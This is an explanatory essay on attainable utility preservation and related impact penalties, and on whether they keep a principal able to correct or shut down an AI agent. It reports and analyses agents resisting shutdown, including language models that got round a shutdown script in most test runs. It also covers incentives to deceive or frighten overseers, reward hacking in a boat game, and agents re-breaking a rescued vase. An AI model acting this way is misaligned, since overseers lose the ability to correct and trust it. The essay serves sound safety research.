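# Can option-preserving impact penalties keep humans in control without a model of humans?

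## Why anyone would protect human control without a model of humans

An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to an AI agent's objective so that the agent does its job without large side effects. Option-preserving impact measures penalize the agent for changing which goals or states remain achievable. The best known is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which reduces the agent's reward when its actions change how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Most of the founding papers date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers still build on them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, keeps the core of AUP but adjusts the strength of the penalty while the system runs.

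These penalties matter for human control because their definitions don't mention humans. Here, an AI system's principal is the person or group entitled to instruct, correct and shut it down, and a human model is any representation of what people want, think or will do. Some researchers hoped that an agent that keeps options open in general would also leave its principal able to correct it, without anyone having to build a human model.

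### Agents, rewards and corrections

Most work on impact measures uses reinforcement learning, a training method in which, as Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts it for a general audience, a model learns by trial and error to maximize a reward that its trainer establishes. The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. At each time step the agent is in some state from the set $\mathcal{S}$ and takes some action from the set $\mathcal{A}$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function $R$ returns a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

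$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one, so the agent is quite farsighted. At $\gamma = 0.5$, rewards more than a few steps away would barely affect its choices.

All of this depends on $R$, and people are bad at writing down $R$. In the standard example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the reward for targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles (Google DeepMind, 2020).

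A boat going in circles is harmless because someone notices and rewrites the reward function. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats this process as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers supply a better one after seeing what went wrong. The agent's performance is judged over the whole game by the correct reward function, which nobody has written down yet. The game can go badly in two ways. The agent may do something irreversible before the designers correct the reward function, such as breaking expensive factory equipment, which a better reward function won't repair. The agent may also prevent the designers from making the correction.

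An agent can have an incentive to disable its off switch even if nobody put self-preservation into its reward. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, and expects its principal to switch it off after the current step. If it keeps working, it collects 1 and then nothing. If it spends the current step disabling the switch, it collects nothing now but 1 on every later step, which is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. The same incentive appears for almost any reward that the agent can collect only while running.

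Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the same point about changes of goal in *Corrigibility*. An agent that maximizes a utility function $U$ judges every event by $U$, including its programmers replacing $U$ with something else. The replacement usually scores badly by $U$. This is true even if the agent works out that the programmers meant to give it another goal all along, because $U$ does not reward doing what they meant. The agent therefore has reason to resist the change and to deceive the programmers into thinking that no change is needed.

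How far this applies to real systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. He also discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad takes most of this as evidence against widespread resistance, which seems fair. But his first objection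 also shows that the worry is strongest for an agent that maximizes one explicit reward in which people do not figure, which is the kind of agent Turner and colleagues designed their penalty for.

### The case against modelling people

If an agent is rewarded for doing what its principal wants and must learn what that is, its deference is only as reliable as the model it learns. It accepts shutdown because the principal's wish to shut it down is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which an error in the programmers' parameterized reward function removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The safeguard can therefore fail when it is needed, and Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions.

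Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant went further in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), arguing that human models are dangerous even when they are accurate. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

In the main example, engineers have built a very capable general AI and want it to design mass transit for a new city. They are fairly sure, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, first on invented city data and then on stranger invented data. Its designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The city must then decide whether to build one of them.

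Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a design that looks good is actually good depends on what the system knows. If it knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the engineers is probably good, because the system could not have aimed at their approval. If it also has a model of the engineers, it may have found a design that the model predicts they will approve. A bad design that looks good may well be easier to produce than a good one, and the engineers can tell them apart only by using the judgement that the system has modelled. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, the mutual information between the output and the audit has gone up (knowing one tells you more about the other), so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers instead of the material, whose score becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows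 as it rises.

They concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. When engineers reject odd designs and debug the system until its designs stop looking odd, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only a few times, between versions, whereas a system that contains a human model can optimize against that model continuously. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the same worry about regulation. An independent institution could keep detailed human models private and use them to build simulated safety tests, but developers who had the same models could train their systems specifically to pass those tests.

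Bugs are the next concern. Kumar and Garrabrant think that, however likely a coding error is to cause a catastrophe, the very worst outcomes require information about people. In their example of a flipped sign, a system that mistakenly optimizes puzzle-solving without limit may be lethal, but one that mistakenly optimizes the exact opposite of human preferences is worse. OpenAI had a small-scale version of this bug later that year while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and the model, still writing natural language, learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. The staff were asleep and found out only after training had finished. If the reward had carried no information about human preferences, the same bug could not have steered the model toward what raters were told to mark lowest.

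A bug can also turn knowledge of people into manipulation. A good psychological model tells a system which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that modelling humans and manipulating them are close together in the space of possible designs. They do not measure how close. Their claim is more plausible for general agents than for narrow tools, since a program that forecasts hospital admissions predicts people without manipulating anyone. They add that if a system accurately encodes human values, other actors can threaten the things it values. This risk hardly depends on a bug, because anyone with known goals is open to extortion.

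The last two arguments are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. If so, careless modelling would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. And since people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well may contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling humans raises this risk only slightly.

They do not present any of this as decisive, and they openly acknowledge the drawback. Most of what makes an AI system useful is information about what people want done, and a system without that information has to get its tasks from somewhere else. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the purest attempt to build such a system, "STEM AI", which would train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems and use transparency tools to check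 that it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Such a model would be much less able to trick people. But even if it proved theorems very well, somebody would still have to work out how to use them to make the future better.

Kumar and Garrabrant therefore called only for more practical safety research that does without human models. They listed existing lines of work that qualify: agents that people can safely interrupt, systems with formal specifications, some designs that only answer questions, physical and digital containment, and impact measures. They cautioned, however, that a penalty on side effects makes most sense for an agent that acts directly in the real world, and such an agent will probably need to model humans anyway.

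### Three meanings of "human-model-free"

The caveat sounds like a contradiction, a method free of human models for agents that have them. It stops being one once "human-model-free" has a definite meaning, and there are at least three on offer:

- A human-free objective contains no term for what people want, think or do.
- A human-free world model makes no predictions about people.
- A human-free design owes nothing to its designers' own values, even in such choices as which actions are available or what counts as doing nothing.

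An agent can have a model of humans even when its impact penalty does not. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in gridworlds, small grids of squares on which a simulated agent moves, and based its penalty on randomly generated goals, so the penalty encodes nothing about people. But one of the grids contains a human who paces back and forth, and the planning agents have a perfect model of the grid, so they predict where the human will step. They therefore have a human model, though a very thin one.

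Today's leading AI systems have a very detailed model of humans. Developers first train a large language model to predict text that people wrote, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this requires modelling psychology. In its example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a post he secretly wants himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda believes and what David wants. Later training then adjusts the model so that its answers fit what the developers prefer. This combines knowledge of people with optimization for their approval, which is close to the arrangement Kumar and Garrabrant feared in the case of audits. Anthropic's shorter companion piece, also titled *The persona selection model*, says of human-like behaviour that "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

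Nor is the field trying to get away from this. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains language models on simulated conversations built around users' mental states, with the explicit aim of making the models more aware of the person behind a request. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained 33.4 percentage points on a test of following users' preferences and 13 points on a test of predicting what a character believes. (Another, OLMo-3-7B, got worse on both tasks of that second benchmark, so the gains in reading minds are not uniform.)

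There may be exceptions. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But an agent that learns from experience will learn about whatever affects its reward. That includes people if it works among them, so it would probably develop a model of humans once deployed.

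A human-free world model is mostly unachievable for the systems that matter now, which undercuts a good part of Kumar and Garrabrant's case. Adding an impact penalty to an agent built on a language model removes none of what the agent knows about its overseers, so if that knowledge makes manipulation easier, it still does with the penalty in place. The remaining arguments concern the objective. If a penalty encodes no human values, a sign error can't invert them, and the penalty doesn't stop working because a learned model of the principal's wishes was wrong, which was Carey's worry. It is less clear that the design is also human-free, because someone had to choose the details of the penalty.

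*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, starts from the intuition that a bad impact is a loss of our ability to achieve our goals. Turner considers measuring what humanity can attain, but calls that "pretty complicated" and uses what the agent can attain "as a proxy". The 2019 paper states that an agent that keeps a range of arbitrary goals within its reach will often keep the correct goal within reach too, "even without knowing anything about it". Strictly, this means only that the agent stays able to pursue the right goal once someone gives it that goal. Control also requires that the principal can still give it. Turner and colleagues are aware of the difference, and they penalized gains in ability as well as losses partly so that the agent would incur a penalty for avoiding shutdown.

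Four years earlier, Soares and colleagues had doubted that penalties could do this. They thought that explicit penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button would only lead the agent to search for forms of deception that the definition had missed. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. AUP lists no forbidden acts and instead penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve. That may leave fewer gaps for the agent to find, or it may only move them. The question is whether an agent that is penalized for every change in its own abilities, and whose objective doesn't refer to its principal, will leave that principal as able to instruct it, correct it and switch it off as before.

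## How attainable utility preservation scores an action

To calculate the AUP penalty for an action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each goal on a list if it took the action and if it did nothing. The bigger the difference, the bigger the penalty. The goals are used only to measure this difference, and the agent isn't meant to pursue them.

### The formula

Turner and colleagues add a no-op action and an auxiliary set to the Markov decision process. The no-op action, written $\varnothing$, lets the agent do nothing for one time step. The auxiliary set is a finite list of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Each is an alternative goal that assigns a reward to every action in every state. The list need not include the correct reward function.

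The agent then needs a Q-value for each auxiliary goal. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward the agent would collect for goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued $R_i$ as well as possible from then on:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action the agent could take there. The Q-value is the attainable utility of $R_i$ after the action. It is hypothetical because the agent never switches to $R_i$. The agent can learn these values by trial and error while it learns its main task.

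The penalty adds up the changes in attainable utility, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

A second quantity records how much the agent could attain in total by doing nothing at this step:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent maximizes the discounted sum of the following reward, where $R$ is the reward for its actual task and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the penalty:

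$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\cdot\dfrac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

PENALTY has to be scaled because rewards have no natural unit. If a designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by 100, the best way to pursue each goal stays the same, but PENALTY becomes 100 times larger. Without SCALE, this would make the agent far more cautious. SCALE grows by the same factor, so dividing PENALTY by SCALE cancels the change.

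Dividing by SCALE does not remove the effect of adding a constant $b$ to every auxiliary reward. This change also leaves the best policies the same, but it raises every Q-value by $b/(1-\gamma)$. That amount cancels in PENALTY but stays in SCALE, so a large constant shrinks the scaled penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore let designers divide by the penalty of a mild reference action instead, which removes the constant too. The task reward $R$ also has a unit, so doubling $R$ requires doubling $\lambda$ to get the same behaviour.

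### A crate in the way

One of the test grids, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), has a crate on the agent's shortest route. The agent can push the crate into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the crate recoverable. In a simplified version, the agent either pushes the crate into the corner or walks round it. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. Goal 1 rewards having the crate in the middle of the room, and goal 2 has nothing to do with the crate. If the agent does nothing, their attainable utilities are 10 and 6, so SCALE is 16. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the weight Turner and colleagues used, the scores are:

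| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | PENALTY | Weighted penalty | Task reward | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.251 | 1 | 0.749 |
| Walk round the crate | 9.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.98 | 0.959 |

An ordinary agent pushes the crate because 1 is more than 0.98, while the AUP agent walks round it. The designer doesn't have to specify that crates matter or that a crate gets stuck in a corner.

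Walking round still incurs a small penalty, because it takes the agent further from the crate, so goal 1 would take longer to achieve. This part of the penalty depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. With a low $\gamma$, every move looks like a large change. In the crate grid, Turner and colleagues got the best results at about $\gamma = 0.996$. Above that, the auxiliary Q-values took too much experience to learn.

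In the example, walking round scores higher than pushing when $\lambda$ is above about 0.06, and higher than doing nothing until $\lambda$ reaches about 31. The upper limit is much lower in the actual gridworlds, because reaching the goal square ends the episode. Every auxiliary attainable utility then drops to zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. The reward for finishing is therefore $1-\lambda$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

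Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the range of useful values can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers $\lambda$ in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

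### What the agent compares its action with

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that penalties on side effects usually measure change from a baseline in which the agent takes no action. But "no action" can mean no action ever or no action now, and the difference matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests the options with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward for taking it off and should then leave it alone.

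The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works for the vase, which was intact at the start, but it fails when the belt carries something people want carried. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the vase with a dish of sushi, which a hungry diner eats at the end of the belt. The agent had to reach a square elsewhere and could do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. Agents that compared attainable utilities with the starting state took the sushi off the belt anyway, because once the diner has eaten it, every goal involving sushi is out of reach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had predicted this kind of interference, since an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state will resist all change, including changes that people make.

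The inaction baseline fixes this. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But the vase breaks in that world, so rescuing it departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every later step. If the penalty is 0.05 a step and fifteen steps remain, the total for leaving the vase safe is 0.75. The agent therefore scores higher if it rescues the vase, collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Researchers call this offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues observed it in their experiments.

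Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop the agent from putting the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from its current state. It is penalized for the rescue once, in the same step that earns the reward. One step later, the vase is off the belt whether or not the agent acts, so leaving it there adds no penalty, while putting it back would. The AUP formula uses this baseline because $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ is evaluated at the current state $s$.

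The repair creates a problem with delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. One step after the action, the vase is still whole, and the agent's attainable utilities have hardly changed. This is because a Q-value assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from now on, and an agent that wanted the vase would take it back. By the next step, the vase is on the belt in both branches of the comparison, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

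To account for delayed effects, the planning agents in Turner and colleagues' tests use two simulations, called rollouts, that run until step nine of the episode. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing throughout. The agents compare the attainable utilities at the two end points, when the vase is broken in one simulation and whole in the other. Krakovna and colleagues compare the simulations at every future step, giving later steps less weight, so that damage after a fixed cut-off still counts. Lindner and colleagues object that assuming the agent does nothing after one action is a poor way to evaluate actions that come in sequences. For example, a simulation of a jump would leave out the agent's preparation for landing.

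Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent some delayed effects of its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the rollout it then does nothing and the door stays open. Once it is outside, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door does not cancel the earlier penalty. AUP would even penalize closing the door, since that changes what the agent can attain compared with doing nothing.

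People would want the agent to undo the effect here, whereas undoing the vase's rescue was perverse. Lindner and colleagues point out that existing baselines either permit both kinds of offsetting or remove the incentive for both, and they consider the problem unsolved. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

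### Paying for gains as well as losses

AUP takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as less able. A designer could instead penalize only decreases by replacing $|d|$ with $\max(d,0)$, where $d$ is the baseline value minus the new one.

Suppose the agent in the crate example could pick up a master key that raises the attainable utility of goal 2 from 6 to 12. A decrease-only penalty for this action would be zero. The AUP penalty would be $0.67 \times 6/16 \approx 0.251$, the same as for wedging the crate in the corner.

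Gains are penalized to keep humans in control, because avoiding shutdown is a gain compared with being shut down. If damage were the only worry, penalizing gains would look odd, since an agent that becomes better at pursuing the correct goal has harmed nobody.

Turner and colleagues' experiments separate the effects of the two choices. They ran variants of AUP on five gridworlds, in which the agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 for a particular side effect, a loss it couldn't observe. Full AUP with rollouts did well on all five. The starting-state variant blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the inaction variant put the vase back on the belt. The decrease-only variant did well on the tests with the crate, a pacing human, the vase and the pallet, and failed only the test with an off switch, so that test is the only experimental evidence for penalizing gains.

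Penalizing increases as well as decreases can discourage beneficial side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. An impact penalty would discourage the agent from using it. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warned in 2018 that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does.

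### Reachability, future tasks and empowerment

AUP has several close relatives. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already there, close to 1 if the state is near, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline state $s'_t$:

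$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(\mathcal{R}(s'_t;s)-\mathcal{R}(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

Averaging over states works better than only checking whether an action is reversible. In the full crate grid, the agent must move the crate to get past. Even the careful push is strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the crate and cannot restore the exact starting arrangement. A penalty based only on irreversibility is therefore the same for both pushes, so the agent takes the shortcut. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a larger penalty because that push makes many more states unreachable.

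AUP generalizes reachability, since attainable utility is essentially reachability when each state has its own auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. AUP needs less computation than relative reachability because it can use a short list of goals instead of a value for every pair of states, but it may not make the agent any safer. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests in Turner and colleagues' comparison, where it used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases. They expected it to pass all five with AUP's baseline and absolute values. The gridworld results therefore support those two choices, but they provide little evidence about whether attainable utility is a better measure than reachability.

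The future-task method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, pays a bonus instead of charging a penalty. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for how well it could carry out a possible next task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_t,s'_t) = \beta\cdot D(s_t)\cdot\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s_t,s'_t)$$

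$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. In the paper, each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

The value $V_i^*$ involves a comparison with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. If nothing happens by chance, and the real agent needs $n$ steps to complete the task while the reference agent needs $n'$, then

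$$V_i^* = \min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 4$ and $n' = 2$, the agent gets credit of 0.656 for that task instead of the default 0.81. If the reference agent cannot complete the task, the credit is zero whatever the real agent does. This removes the reason to take the diner's sushi, since an agent that had done nothing would have no sushi either. In the experiments, agents interfered with the sushi in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. It cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, but on the hardest grid it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

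Because of the minimum, the method neither rewards nor penalizes extra ability. Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic environments it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which counts only decreases in reachability. It gives an agent no reason to avoid gaining power, so it does not suit anyone who wants to penalize such gains to keep humans in control.

Another approach is to penalize an agent's empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between its actions and the future state, or roughly how precisely it can determine what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and would have more if it had a key. Amodei and colleagues considered this penalty as a way to keep agents out of positions where they could easily do harm, but they identified several faults. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent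 only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. Someone who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximal empowerment, although the effect on the world is trivial. An agent could also reduce its empowerment by destroying a vase, because it would no longer have the option of breaking it later.

Penalizing only the loss of empowerment relative to a baseline avoids rewarding that sort of destruction, but it misses some changes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could replace one reachable state with another and keep its empowerment constant. AUP measures the change in attainable utility separately for each goal. If an action swaps the attainable utilities in the crate example, from 10 and 6 to 6 and 10, the total doesn't change, but PENALTY is 8.

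All of these methods measure what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes AUP and the future-task method as protecting the agent's own options.

### Why random goals can protect the right one

Turner and colleagues use random goals, each of which gives every state of the grid a reward between 0 and 1. One goal might give a high reward when the agent stands in the third square with the crate two squares to the left. It is not obvious why preserving the ability to pursue goals like this should preserve anything people care about.

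Their explanation is that attainable utilities are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. For example, suppose a farsighted agent can bring about any of ten final arrangements, and an action would leave it only two. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the best for a random goal, so there is an 80% chance that the action removes the best one. On average, the best reward still available falls from about 0.91 to 0.67. The chance that five random goals all keep their best arrangements is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If each arrangement is also equally likely to be the best for the correct goal, that goal faces the same risk, and the penalty protects it without anyone having identified it.

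This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that five auxiliary goals were enough, although they used 30 by default. They argue that if attainable utilities were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble their real objective.

The same calculation also indicates where the method is weak. If an action removes one arrangement out of ten thousand, and the correct goal depends on that one, five random goals will almost certainly miss it. Random goals protect against broad losses of options, and anything narrower requires someone to choose the goals with care. (A later revision of the penalty drops the list and uses the agent's own goal.)

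Results from a much larger environment are encouraging but harder to interpret. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living cells form fragile patterns, and found that a single auxiliary goal was enough. The goal was the output of a neural network that had learned to compress each view of the game into one number. Turner reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that on one task the AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty and earned 11% more reward. On another task, it removed only a quarter of the side effects. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not improve the results, which surprised him. If the correlation argument were the whole explanation, more goals should help, or at least not hurt, so something else also affects the results,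 perhaps errors in the learned Q-values.

Turner also tested the claim about unknown goals directly in his thesis. He let agents act for ten steps, then revealed a new goal and measured how well they could do on it overall. Over 1,000 random goals in the crate grid, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent on 78%. In the grid with the pacing human it won on only 49%, although its wins there were larger than its losses. It also did far better on the goal the designers had in mind, and only slightly worse on the exact opposite of that goal. This is good evidence that the penalty keeps an agent open to redirection, at least in grids this small.

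The thesis offers a theory of why this should work. Suppose a human reveals the correct goal at some point, with probability $p$ at each step, and until then the agent knows only which goals are plausible. Turner proves that the agent does best by maximizing

$$\bar{R}(s_t) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s_t^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_t)\right]$$

up to the moment of correction, with a somewhat lower discount factor. $\bar{R}$ is the average of the plausible goals, $V_R^*(s_t)$ is the attainable utility of goal $R$ in the current state, and $s_t^{\varnothing}$ is the state in which the agent would be if it had done nothing since the start. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ plays the part of $\lambda$, so a 40% chance of correction at each step gives a weight of 0.67. (The thesis states that this weight goes to infinity as $p$ goes to zero, but the formula has it going to zero.)

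The expression resembles AUP but has no absolute value, so the agent earns a bonus whenever it becomes more able to pursue the plausible goals. On this theory, an agent that expects new instructions should gather as much power as it can to prepare for them. Turner acknowledges the danger that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it. His proof rules this out by assuming that the human can only announce the goal, at a time that does not depend on the agent's actions.

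## What it means for a principal to stay in control

Outside Turner's proof, a principal can lose the power to give the agent a new goal. Testing whether an impact penalty prevents this loss requires a definition of control that doesn't refer to the penalty. Researchers have proposed several, some as lists of required behaviour and others as formulas.

### What a corrigible agent must do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they set four requirements:

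- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

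An agent can meet some of these and fail others. For example, an agent that stops as soon as someone presses its shutdown button might still talk its programmers out of pressing it. It might notice that the button's wire has corroded and keep working without telling anyone. Or it might start a subagent, another system that acts in its place, and then stop on command while the subagent finishes the job.

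Soares and colleagues also studied shutdown by itself, as a small model of the wider problem. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent stop when someone presses the button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, ensures that any subagents it builds also obey, and otherwise leaves it to do its job. Without the condition on causing a press, the agent could gain by alarming its programmers. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 from doing its job and 12 from stopping on command, and expects a 10% chance that someone presses the button. Its expected utility is 10.2. If it could raise that chance to 90% by frightening the programmers, and doing so reduced the utility from its job to 9, its expected utility would be $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.7$, so it would frighten them on purpose.

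If stopping gives the agent less utility than doing the job, it again has a reason to disable the button. Making the two utilities equal removes both incentives in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions.

Later writers often keep only part of the list. Thorstad discusses tolerance of shutdown and sets deception, repair and preservation aside. He also cites a narrower formulation by Elliott Thornley, whose agent must shut down on command, not try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The shutdown tests on language models that Thorstad discusses are mainly evidence about tolerance. A model that passed them might still deceive its overseers about something else, or fail to report a broken safety measure.

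The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the word much more broadly. In a 2017 post, also titled *Corrigibility*, he asks for AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. The AI should also help ensure that all this continues. An agent that never resists anyone and never volunteers information could satisfy most of Soares and colleagues' list but not Christiano's. This matters because a principal who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to use the off switch.

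Christiano's agent turns off because its overseer wants it to at that moment, so nobody has to balance its payoffs. He thinks this requires only a modest model of humans, since it is easy to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press "off" and don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because its long-term values match its overseer's. If the match is even slightly off, the two become adversaries. But an agent with a roughly accurate idea of what its overseer wants can work out that the overseer would want it to have a more accurate one, so early errors should shrink as it builds successors.

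Christiano grants that a learned disposition of this kind can fail as other learned behaviour does, so it can't be the safeguard against such failures. He also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weak, then behave quite differently when it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons and would not be a principle for it to reconsider. Whether this is true depends on how training embeds the disposition, which neither of them could observe in 2017.

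Christiano's definition is probably too demanding a target for an impact penalty, because it requires the agent to keep people informed. An agent that does nothing has an AUP penalty of zero but doesn't inform anyone.

Any definition also has to specify who is in control. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one reader describes an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct the AI, the other would have no reason to trust the treaty. One reply suggests making the AI answer to a judiciary, although someone would then have to design the judiciary. Neither party to the treaty would then be the AI's principal.

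### Non-obstruction

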